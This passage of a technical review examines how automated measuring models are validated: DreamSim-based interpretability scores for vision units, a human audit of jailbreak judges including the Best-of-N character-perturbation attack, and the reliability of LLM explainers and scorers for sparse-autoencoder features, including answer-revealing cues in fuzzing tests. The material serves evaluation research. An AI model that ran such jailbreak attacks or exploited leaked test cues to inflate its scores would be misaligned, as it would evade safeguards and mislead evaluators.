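Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, turned the two-choice task into a graded score. Call the strongly activating examples $E^+$, the weakly activating ones $E^-$, and the two new images $q^+$ and $q^-$, where $q^+$ is the correct answer. Let $s(q,E)$ be the average similarity between a new image and the nine images in a set. The method first calculates how much closer each new image is to the strong examples than to the weak ones:

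$$\Delta_+=s(q^+,E^+)-s(q^+,E^-),\qquad \Delta_-=s(q^-,E^+)-s(q^-,E^-)$$

It then converts the difference into a probability of answering correctly:

$$p=\sigma\big(\alpha(\Delta_+-\Delta_-)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 tasks with different images. The similarity metric is DreamSim. The constant $\alpha$ controls how quickly the probability rises, and Zimmermann and colleagues set it to 0.16 based on a fit to 5% of the units with human scores.

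Suppose the correct image has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong examples and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the other image has 0.3 and 0.4. Then $\Delta_+$ is 0.3, $\Delta_-$ is −0.1 and the difference is 0.4. The published formula multiplies this difference by 0.16. Since cosines lie between −1 and 1, that would limit scores to about 0.65, but the reported scores reach 0.99. The actual calculation presumably divides by 0.16, which gives a probability of 0.92 in this example.

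Zimmermann and colleagues compared the MIS with the human scores, which cover 14 conditions because two of the nine models had been tested in several settings. They then tested how sensitive the MIS is to the similarity model by replacing DreamSim with LPIPS (using AlexNet) or DISTS (using VGG). The table gives each version's Pearson correlation with the human scores.

| Similarity metric | Averages per model | Single units |
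|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The choice of metric hardly matters for averages per model. Their rank correlations with human scores are 0.94 for DreamSim, 0.95 for LPIPS and 0.96 for DISTS, and differences this small mean little with 14 conditions. The choice matters a great deal for single units, where LPIPS explains about a quarter of the variation in human scores and DreamSim almost two thirds (these shares are the squares of the correlations).

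No metric could reach a correlation of 1, because each human score comes from about 30 answers and is therefore noisy. If people's true success rate on a unit is 80%, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 7 points. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated this noise and estimated the highest achievable correlation, the *noise ceiling*, at 0.82. DreamSim's correlation is close to that ceiling.

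They also tested the score on units that nobody had rated. They chose the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these from GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, and recruited 236 people to do the two-choice task. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between. The correlation between MIS and human scores was 0.85. Choosing extreme units makes a high correlation easier to achieve, but the experiment is still strong evidence because the predictions were made before the human answers were collected.

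### How averages hide the difference

An instrument can be useless for single units and still rank models perfectly. Suppose two models have two units each:

| Unit | Human score | Instrument's score |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first unit | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Model A, second unit | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Model B, first unit | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Model B, second unit | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Across the four units, the correlation with the human scores is exactly zero. Yet both columns average 0.8 for model A and 0.6 for model B, because the errors within each model cancel out.

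Larger samples have the same effect. The human data cover about 85 units per model. If an instrument's error on a single unit is typically 0.2, and the errors are independent, the average over 85 units is off by only about 0.02. The errors cancel only if the instrument doesn't consistently score a model too high or too low. The high correlations per model suggest that none of the three metrics has a strong bias of this kind on the nine models that people tested.

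LPIPS would therefore have been good enough to compare those nine models, but not to find the units within one model that people can understand. This matters for *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026), which proposes replacing human subjects with metrics such as DreamSim and LPIPS in tests of single neurons and sparse autoencoder features. The task in these tests is to find the odd one out among several images rather than to choose between two, so the correlations above may not carry over exactly. But the tests score individual units, and the two metrics differed most on those.

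### The ranking of 835 models

The MIS was used mainly to survey 835 vision models. Average scores ran from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet, one of the older models, scored highest. Models with higher accuracy on ImageNet tended to be less interpretable. The paper reports a Pearson correlation of −0.5 in its text and −0.54 in its plot.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not repeat the ranking or this negative correlation with another similarity metric. They recomputed the ranking with harder tasks, and again using each model's least interpretable units instead of its average, but used DreamSim both times. The sensitivity study covers only the comparison with human scores.

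The negative correlation would probably hold after a swap. LPIPS and DreamSim each have a Pearson correlation of 0.98 with the same human scores, so their correlation with each other across the 14 tested conditions must be at least 0.92. A similar pattern appeared within a single network, where differences in architecture can't be the cause. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, its average MIS rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data and then fell as accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colours, and later replaces them with features that are harder to recognise.

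But a bias in the metric could produce the same pattern. DreamSim is sensitive to colour, so it may overestimate how easily people can interpret units that respond to simple colours, and underestimate it for units that respond to complex concepts. If accurate models have more complex units, they would then score too low. The scores of the 826 models without human data also fall in a narrow range, so a small bias could move a model many places in the ranking. LPIPS would be a weak check on this bias, because it responds even more to colour and texture. A metric that gives more weight to meaning would be a better check, as would human tests of a few highly accurate models.

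The survey found that deeper layers tended to be more interpretable, though the trend reversed near both ends of the network. This finding needs the same check because a metric's errors can depend on depth. Klindt and colleagues found that LPIPS matches people less well in later layers. Averaging also makes the trend look stronger than it is for individual layers. For convolutional and linear layers, the rank correlation between depth and MIS is 0.85 when the layers are averaged in 30 groups, but 0.43 when each layer counts separately.

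Swapping in a new similarity metric would take little computing time compared with the original survey, which took about 1,000 GPU hours. Most of that time went on finding the images that activate each unit. With those images saved, only the similarities would need to be recomputed.

### An audit of jailbreak judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most detailed human check of jailbreak judges described here, in which people labelled 6,642 model outputs. The researchers used five attacks with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

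The labellers rated each output from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves and used a labelling company for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the company's assignments, they agreed with 95% of its harmful-or-harmless labels. This agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.85 if both groups labelled outputs harmful at the rate found in the whole dataset.

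People rated 1,437 outputs (21.6%) as harmful and 5,205 (78.4%) as harmless. The paper swaps these percentages, giving 78% as harmful and 22% as harmless. It also reports that the number of outputs fell as the ratings rose from 1 to 5, which fits the counts. The fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT had already flagged every output in the dataset, so people rejected almost four in five of its flags. The printed percentages would wrongly imply that most of the flags were right. The rejection rate isn't StrongREJECT's error rate in general, because it depends on the mix of attacks and models that the researchers chose to label.

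The researchers tested the other judges on a subset of 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples for each pair of attack and model. On average, the judges did little better than the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Their accuracy depended on which model wrote the output. On direct requests, without any jailbreak, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma.

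These figures bear directly on the earlier condition that a judge's error rates must be constant across systems. On a balanced sample, accuracy is the average of the judge's sensitivity $s$ and its success rate on harmless outputs, $1-f$. Youden's J, which determines how well a judge preserves differences between systems, is therefore

$$J=s-f=2\times\text{accuracy}-1$$

J is −0.10 for Llama and 0.16 for Gemma, so the condition appears to fail. But the samples are small, with an average of about 137 outputs for each of the 20 pairs of attack and model. That gives a margin of error of about 12 points on a difference between two accuracies. The observed difference is 13 points, so this one comparison is only just distinguishable from chance.

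A different threshold would not have fixed the judges' poor performance. The researchers varied JailJudge's threshold on outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and found AUCs between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack. Combining the four judges did not help much either, partly because they made many of the same errors.

### From the best attack to the worst

Judge errors changed the measured ranking of the attacks. Best-of-N (BoN) randomly changes characters in a request, tries up to 10,000 versions and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful. Each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to mistake a harmless output for a harmful one. The earlier example showed this effect with 50 attempts, and BoN can make 200 times as many.

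To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged outputs that people also rated harmful. This correction produced the reversal mentioned earlier, moving BoN from first place to last on Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model. If the correction is right, a researcher relying on the uncorrected rates would have named the wrong attack as the greatest threat.

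The correction is incomplete, though, because precision accounts only for false alarms. Suppose a share $p$ of attempts truly succeed and a judge with sensitivity $s$ reports a success rate of $q$. The precision is $sp/q$, so multiplying it by the reported rate gives

$$q\times\text{precision}=s\,p$$

The corrected rate is therefore too low by a factor equal to the judge's sensitivity. If the judge misses more successes for one attack than for another, the corrected order can still be wrong. In this invented example, attack A has the higher true rate, but the correction puts it behind attack B:

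| | Reported rate | Precision | Corrected rate | Sensitivity | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Attack B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The audit can reveal StrongREJECT's false alarms, but it can't supply the missing sensitivities. People labelled only the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, so they never saw the harmful ones it missed. The researchers limited the labelling in this way because most attempts end in a plain refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget.

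Selecting the outputs in this way also made the test harder. Suppose an evaluation produces 900 plain refusals, which every judge labels correctly, and 100 outputs that StrongREJECT flags. A judge that labels 55% of the flagged outputs correctly is right on 95.5% of all 1,000. The comparison with a coin flip therefore applies only to outputs that one judge had already flagged, not to everything a model writes. The flagged outputs still matter because they largely determine the attack success rate.

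BoN's fall to last place also depends on the number of flagged outputs counted per request. The correction assumes each success rests on one flagged output. If a judge's precision is 20% and its errors are independent, five flagged outputs for a request have a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of including at least one that is truly harmful. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first.

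They also propose ReliableBench, a set of 41 requests that are easier to judge. The judges' average accuracy on these requests is 70%, up from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Some of this improvement is probably luck, because the researchers chose the requests using the judges' accuracy on the same labelled data. Restricting a benchmark to easily judged requests also changes what it measures. A model could look safer on ReliableBench because its failures involve subtler harms.

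### The limits of human labels

The quality of human labels limits how finely they can rank measuring models. DreamSim's correlation of 0.80 is so close to the noise ceiling of 0.82 that a clearly better metric might not score measurably higher. Zimmermann and colleagues note that detecting future improvements may require more human answers. Collecting more answers per unit would reduce the noise, but would not resolve a disagreement about what people should be judging.

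Labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether a model complied with a jailbreak, not whether its answer would work, so instructions for malware that could never run could count as harmful. A judge that looks for dangerous information might call the same answer harmless, which would be correct by its own definition, but the audit would count it as an error. The low accuracies therefore reflect both judges' mistakes and differences in definition, and the labels cannot separate the two.

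Which of three images is the odd one out can depend on the attribute being compared. If the images show a red cow standing, a red cow lying down and a white cow standing, the odd one out is the white cow by colour but the cow lying down by pose. LPIPS and DreamSim give only one distance for each pair of images, so they give the same answer for both attributes and must be wrong for at least one.

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (Wang, Nitzan and colleagues, 2026) reports about a million human judgements. For each of 24,342 sets of three images, people picked the odd one out several times, each time based on a different aspect, such as lighting, pose or background. The table shows how often each instrument's choice matched a randomly chosen rater's.

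| Instrument | Agreement with a rater |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told which aspect to compare | 58.4% |
| TPIPS, a model trained on these judgements | 64.7% |
| Another rater | 67.5% |

DreamSim scores much lower here than on its own data because this test is harder. It has three options, the images differ in several ways at once, and people often disagree, whereas DreamSim's data kept only unanimous choices. As with the classifiers, agreement between raters isn't a ceiling, because a model that always chose the most popular answer would score above 67.5%.

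A model trained on human judgements may also agree with people less on new material. On its own test images, TPIPS agreed with raters 2.8 points less than the raters agreed with each other. On outputs from 17 image-processing algorithms not in its training data, the gap was 10.0 points, though TPIPS still did better than the alternatives. Wang and colleagues note that their raters don't represent all viewers, and that a model proposed the aspects to compare, so the dataset may leave out aspects that such models overlook. A measuring model could therefore match these labels perfectly and still miss differences that other people would notice.

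## What moves automated interpretability scores

To interpret features of language models, researchers use two other language models, the explainer and the scorer, in place of the people and similarity metrics used for vision units. The score depends on both models, the texts they see and the test design, so researchers can compare the effect of changing a model with the effect of changing the texts or the test design.

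A score is *reliable* if it stays the same when something irrelevant changes, such as which examples a sampler picks. It is *valid* if it measures what it is meant to measure. A reliable score can still be invalid, but a score that varies at random cannot validly measure a single feature.

### One feature, four scores

Feature 2208 from *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the usual scoring methods. It belongs to a sparse autoencoder trained on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The researchers took the 100 sequences of 32 tokens on which the feature was most active, drew ten at random and showed them to the explainer, Google's Gemini Flash. Gemini Flash described the feature as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". It then acted as the scorer and tested the description in four ways.

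In *simulation*, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, the scorer reads a feature's description and predicts how active the feature will be. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 0 is chance level.

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced *detection* and *fuzzing* to make scoring cheaper. In detection, the scorer decides whether each sequence fits the description. Here it saw the ten sequences with the highest activity and ten random ones on which the feature was inactive. The score is the AUC, which for yes-or-no answers is the average of the share of active sequences accepted and the share of inactive sequences rejected. A score of 0.65 therefore means 13 right answers out of 20. In fuzzing, some tokens in each sequence are marked, and the scorer decides whether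 those tokens fit the description. A description that names the right tokens but misses their context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection.

*Purity* measures whether the feature is most active on sequences that express the described concept. The scorer rates each sequence as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The method drops the partial cases, sorts the rest from most to least active by the feature's actual activity, and calculates the average precision. If the sorted sequences run yes, no, yes, no, the precision is 1 at the first yes and 2/3 at the second, so the score is the average of the two, 0.83.

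Van der Ben and colleagues repeated the whole procedure for five random draws of ten sequences:

| Draw | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.251 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.395 |
| Second | 0.729 | 0.650 | 0.600 | 0.793 |
| Third | 0.498 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.443 |
| Fourth | −0.008 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.415 |
| Fifth | −0.177 | 0.650 | 0.550 | 0.303 |

The first, second and fourth draws produced the same description word for word, but its simulation scores were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008. The detection score did not change, partly because its scale is coarse, with each of the 20 answers worth 0.05.

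The published prompt may explain some of the swings in simulation scores. The paper describes a prediction for every token, but the prompt specifies one number per text. If the correlation is calculated from about 20 numbers, chance alone would typically move it by about 0.2.

### Corpus, draw, explainer and wording

The full study covered about 250 features per experiment on each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. It changed one part of the pipeline at a time. The corpus was the Pile (the mixed text collection used to train the autoencoders), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or GitHub source code. The study also varied the random draw of examples (five draws), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of each description (the original or one of three paraphrases). Gemini Flash was the scorer throughout.

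To measure reliability, the researchers used the *intraclass correlation coefficient* (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one feature's score across conditions. By convention, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate and anything lower is poor. Suppose three features score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with one explainer and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 with another. The estimated variances are 0.03 between features and 0.02 within them, so the ICC is 0.6. The two explainers rank the features identically, but the second scores each feature 0.2 higher, which lowers the ICC. The estimate can fall below zero when features differ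 less than noise alone would make them differ.

| What changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| Corpus | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| Draw | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
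| Explainer | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| Paraphrase | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Swapping the explainer left detection scores fairly reliable (0.747 and 0.846) but made fuzzing scores unreliable (0.295 and 0.129). Changing the corpus or the draw of text usually reduced reliability more, with many values near zero.

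An ICC of 0.747 is still weak support for picking out individual features. The published overlap figures imply that the two explainers' top-ten lists under detection on Pythia shared only one feature, where chance would give 0.4. Ties probably contributed, since detection scores come in steps of 0.05 and most features lie within a step or two of the average. As with LPIPS and the vision units, the averages hid this disagreement about single features. Detection on Pythia averaged 0.643 with one explainer and 0.637 with the other.

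A low ICC across corpora can reflect a feature's specialisation. For example, a feature that responds to legal language may correctly score high on contracts and low on source code. But van der Ben and colleagues also found poor reliability between the Pile and C4, where specialisation is a less likely explanation because both are general collections.

Part of the instability across draws comes from the features' scores rising or falling together. The average simulation score over all features in the five draws was 0.206, 0.273, 0.522, 0.081 and −0.124 on Pythia, and 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128 on Apertus. Independent sampling noise would mostly cancel out over so many features and would not repeat so closely on a second model. Each draw must have affected all the features in a similar way, perhaps because one random seed picked the same positions from every feature's list of 100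 sequences. If so, some of this variance is specific to the study's sampling. The order of the features also changed between draws, and the ten best features under simulation overlapped no more than they would by chance.

### The explainer's share of the variance

To compare the sources of variation directly, the study fitted a model in which each score is an overall average plus separate contributions from the feature and the conditions. The model estimates how much each contribution varies, and the table gives each source's share of the total variation as a percentage.

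| Model and method | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
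| Apertus, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The shares in each row exclude differences between features and add up to about 100%, so they only show how large each of the five sources is relative to the others. The explainer accounts for 5% to 11%, and corpus and draw together account for 37% to 88%. Architecture, meaning which of three types of sparse autoencoder produced the features, accounts for less than the other four sources combined in every row, but for detection on Apertus it exceeds both the explainer and the paraphrase.

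These shares depend on which alternatives the researchers chose. The two explainers are small models of similar ability, while the corpora range from web text to source code. If the researchers had compared a weak explainer with a frontier model, using only web text, the explainer's share could have been much larger.

The figure for architecture on Apertus is also uncertain. In the architecture experiment, one autoencoder averaged 0.700 on detection, and the other two averaged 0.619 and 0.618. But in the explainer experiment, the first autoencoder averaged 0.617 with what appear to be the same explainer, scorer and corpus. The 0.08 gap between architectures is no larger than the gap between these two measurements of the same autoencoder.

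Larger design differences have a clearer effect on scores. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders with *transcoders*, which learn to predict a network component's output from its input instead of reconstructing one set of activations. With Llama 3.1 70B as both explainer and scorer, a variant called the skip transcoder beat sparse autoencoders on simulation, detection and fuzzing in all five set-ups. In one pair on Pythia-160M, the transcoder scored 80.9% on detection and 86.4% on fuzzing, against 70.2% and 74.6% for the sparse autoencoder. Both designs went through the same pipeline, so a shift that affected all features equally would cancel out of the comparison, but it would not if the scores came from different papers. The transcoders' lead has not been tested with a different scorer.

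Average fuzzing scores in the study by van der Ben and colleagues were only 0.51 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. This helps explain the poor reliability of fuzzing, because a test that performs barely above chance cannot rank features consistently, whichever model writes the descriptions. Fuzzing might be more reliable in the transcoder study, which used 100 examples per feature and features with much higher scores.

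### Similar descriptions with different scores

Comparing descriptions with an embedding model takes little compute, but it does not always show how stable their scores are. Van der Ben and colleagues compared descriptions of the same Pythia feature using E5, a small text-embedding model. The average cosine similarity was 0.84 across corpora, 0.85 across explainers, 0.89 across draws and 0.94 across paraphrases. Simulation scores were least reliable across draws, although descriptions were more alike across draws than across explainers.

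A high E5 cosine doesn't necessarily mean that two descriptions are similar, because E5's cosines seem to be high for almost any pair. One Apertus feature was described as titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia and assembly-language code on GitHub. These descriptions have no obvious concept in common, but their average cosine was 0.814. A cosine of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence of shared meaning unless the researchers also report the typical value for unrelated features. Feature 2208 is a stronger case because the same words received very different scores, so the comparison doesn't depend on an embedding.

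Conversely, another Apertus feature received four unrelated descriptions on the four corpora, ranging from headings to assembly code, but their simulation scores were all between 0.677 and 0.823. Each description may fit the examples from its own corpus without capturing what the feature does in general, so a high score on one corpus is weak evidence that a description is complete.

### Changing the scorer

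Gemini Flash scored everything in these experiments, so they don't test how a different scorer would change the scores. Van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work by Paulo and colleagues, who found that smaller scorers give lower detection and fuzzing scores, and that larger explainers produce better descriptions and higher scores.

A weaker scorer makes more mistakes, which pulls detection scores towards 0.5. As with judges, the ranking of features is sure to hold only if those mistakes affect all features equally. If a small model reads assembly code badly, a feature that responds to such code could drop below one it outranked under a stronger scorer. Readers cannot tell from a lower average score whether the ranking has changed.

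Scorer size matters less when the scorer is an embedding model. Paulo and colleagues also tested this method, which measures how similar each text is to the description. Texts that activate the feature should be more similar to the description than texts that don't. A model with 7 billion parameters did not score significantly better than one with 400 million, though they consider the approach under-investigated.

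*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* tests a published conclusion by swapping both models. The paper ranks features by *dominance*, a feature's average share of the autoencoder's total activity, and reports that the most dominant quarter are harder to interpret. Its scoring method shows the judge three texts with low, medium and high activity and asks it to put them in order using only the description. Across all its autoencoders, judges got the exact order right 61.8% of the time for the dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest. The researchers then crossed two explainers with two judges on six autoencoders:

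| Explainer | Judge | Dominant quarter minus the rest | Autoencoders with a deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B | −11.26 points | 6 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mistral-7B | −3.25 points | 6 of 6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-5.6 Sol | −4.04 points | 5 of 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | −18.84 points | 6 of 6 |

The deficit appears in every combination, but its size varies almost sixfold. The judge's effect depends on which model wrote the descriptions. Changing the judge from Mistral to GPT-5.6 Sol shrinks the deficit for Mistral's descriptions and greatly enlarges it for GPT-5.6 Sol's. The six autoencoders also had an original deficit of 11.26 points, about five times the average. The test therefore supports the direction of the finding where the deficit is large, but doesn't establish it for a typical autoencoder.

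Changing the scoring method can make the deficit disappear. Two autoencoders had deficits of 11.83 and 9.50 points on the ranking test, but a yes-or-no test of marked tokens showed almost no difference between dominant features and the rest (+0.13 and +0.35 points). Yes-or-no tests measure whether a feature is active, while the ranking test also measures how strongly.

A controlled experiment on 80 artificial features with known correct descriptions confirms this difference. The researchers paired each correct description with a false one that swapped only the strong and medium triggers. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A test that predicts activity in discrete steps did so for 67, and the yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22. This is evidence of validity because the correct descriptions don't come from another model. However, the experiment covers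 only errors about strength, which the ranking test was designed to catch.

### Answering without the explanation

A scorer can get a high score without using the description if the test items reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* looked for such clues in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Its main sample covers 500 random features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored test runs. Each run includes 17-token text windows cut around the point of strongest activity, so the peak falls on the ninth token in 91.3% of the active examples. In inactive examples, the pipeline uses a fixed random procedure to mark tokens, and it almost never picks the ninth.

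The researchers tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is marked, without reading the text or the description. Its balanced accuracy, the measure also used for detection, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had judged the same items.

The stored runs do not include the marks, so the researchers rebuilt them from the pipeline's code and had to infer which version had been used. A wrong guess would change only where the marks fall in the inactive examples. If those positions were completely random, the rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. A second rule uses only the number of marks, so a wrong guess would not affect it, and it scores 0.969. It works because inactive examples have 3.6 marks on average and active ones have 1.9.

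A general bound applies to any rule that reads only the marks:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac{1}{2}(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the patterns of marks differ between active and inactive examples. It is 0 if both groups have the same distribution of patterns and 1 if they never share a pattern. A rule that uses only these patterns can score 0.979 only if TV is at least 0.958. If designers gave inactive examples the same distribution of marks as active ones, every such rule would score exactly 0.5, and a scorer would have to use other information to beat chance. The paper derives this remedy but does not test it.

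Other pipelines have related flaws. The current version of the software from Paulo and colleagues always marks the same position in inactive examples, but that position is marked in only 4.3% of active examples. A rule based on that position scores 0.978. OpenAI's published simulation data list each neuron's five most strongly activating texts first. A rule that predicts activity only on those five texts reaches a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which could not have used the order because it did not see it. The detection test in SAEBench, a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders, shows texts without marks, so these rules cannot be applied to it.

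Language models may not use the shortcut, even though it exists. If they had followed the centre mark consistently, they would have scored close to 0.979. They also mostly answered correctly on the few stored items where the mark pointed to the wrong answer. Three scorers accepted 9, 9 and 10 of 11 active examples with an unmarked centre, and all three rejected the five inactive examples with a marked centre. However, the models' accuracy rose somewhat on features where counting marks works better, so it remains unclear whether they use that cue.

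The most direct test of harm used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 49 features by simulation, on the stored windows and on new ones in which the peak could fall anywhere. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored windows to 0.331 on the new ones, and 44 features scored lower. But the stored scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.732 with the new scores, compared with a correlation of 0.512 with a rule that always predicts activity at the centre. The result did not meet the study's preset criterion for harm. The evidence suggests that scores fell overall, and does not show that the cue changes how features rank. The two sets of windows also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive texts, and a test of one scorer on 49 features could miss a partial reordering.

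When each feature was given another feature's description, Jev's score on the new windows fell from 0.331 to 0.013, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.194 to 0.019. Both models were therefore using the descriptions. They received identical inputs, so only the scorer differed, and Llama's score with the correct descriptions was 59% of Jev's.

Scorers trained on flawed data are more worrying. A small network trained on Neuronpedia's windows got most of its apparent skill from how the examples had been cut. It scored 0.526 on new features, but the same network trained without any descriptions still scored 0.438. On windows without the position cue, the version trained with descriptions fell to 0.193.

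### High scores for untrained networks

A scorer may read the description correctly and still give high scores to features that reveal nothing about what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random-weight version. One kept the original starting weights. The other two had new random weights with the same average and spread as the trained ones, either throughout the network or everywhere except the input and output token embeddings. As a control, they also gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent meaning.

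Llama 3.1 70B described and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, fuzzing scores for trained and untrained networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and untrained versions was clearer in smaller models. Detection scoring gave similar results.

A high automated interpretability score is valid if "interpretable" means that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not if it means that the autoencoder has found part of the model's learned computation. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "the" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activity well even in a random network. Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score does not by itself show that the features are products of learning.

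Entropy, a simple measure of how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens, did separate the trained networks from the untrained ones. It is 0 if only one token activates the feature and rises as the activity spreads. In trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer, consistent with later features being more abstract. In untrained models, it tended to be lower and did not grow with depth. The control with random token vectors also had high entropy, so high entropy does not prove abstraction, and the measure is useful only alongside a score on which that control does poorly.

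Heap and colleagues used one model as both explainer and scorer, so their experiment does not measure how the choice of model affects the scores. A better scorer would not necessarily give trivial features lower scores, and it might score a feature for the word "the" even higher, because the description of that feature is correct.

### Scoring without descriptions

Some researchers avoid descriptions altogether. *CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) scores an autoencoder using 5,000 pairs of stories. The stories in each pair share a subject but differ in perspective or context. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the average feature activities for the two stories, the *contrastive score* is the largest entry of $|V_1-V_2|$ after rescaling, so it is high if some feature responds strongly to the difference between the stories. An *independence score* similarly measures how far the activity for a subject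 departs from the average over all subjects. The final score is the sum of these two scores minus a quarter of the autoencoder's sparsity measure.

The scoring uses no language model, so the choice of judge cannot change the result. GPT-4.1 wrote the stories, but they are now a fixed dataset. This removes one source of unreliability but doesn't show that the result is valid, because a feature could respond strongly to the difference between two stories and still be impossible to describe.

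The evidence for *CE-Bench* is its agreement with SAEBench's interpretability scores, which rely on a language model. Across 48 autoencoders, the Spearman correlation was 0.71, and the two methods ranked 77.3% of pairs of autoencoders in the same order. Gulko and colleagues chose the weight of the sparsity term to maximise agreement on these same 48 autoencoders, so the reported agreement is probably too high. Without the sparsity term, the correlation was 0.55. The comparison also uses SAEBench's scores as the reference, so it cannot correct for errors in them.

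A more independent test of interpretability scores is whether they predict usefulness in a practical task, such as *steering*, in which researchers amplify a feature to push a model's output towards a concept. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and compared their interpretability scores with their steering scores. Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was 0.298. Ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score was better at steering in about 65% of pairs. When the researchers used only features that strongly change the model's next-word predictions, steering improved but the correlation fell to about zero.

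An interpretability score is therefore a poor substitute for a steering test, though steering isn't the only reason to want interpretable features. The weak correlation may understate the real relationship, because a language model also judged the steered outputs, and noise in either score would pull the correlation towards zero.

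## Optimising against one measuring model and checking with another

Developers can train a system to score well on the same measuring model that will later evaluate it. Scoring the trained system with other models then shows how much of the improvement carries over. This is a harsher test than re-scoring existing outputs, because training reinforces whatever the first model scores highly, including outputs it overrates.

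### Training on the Fréchet distance

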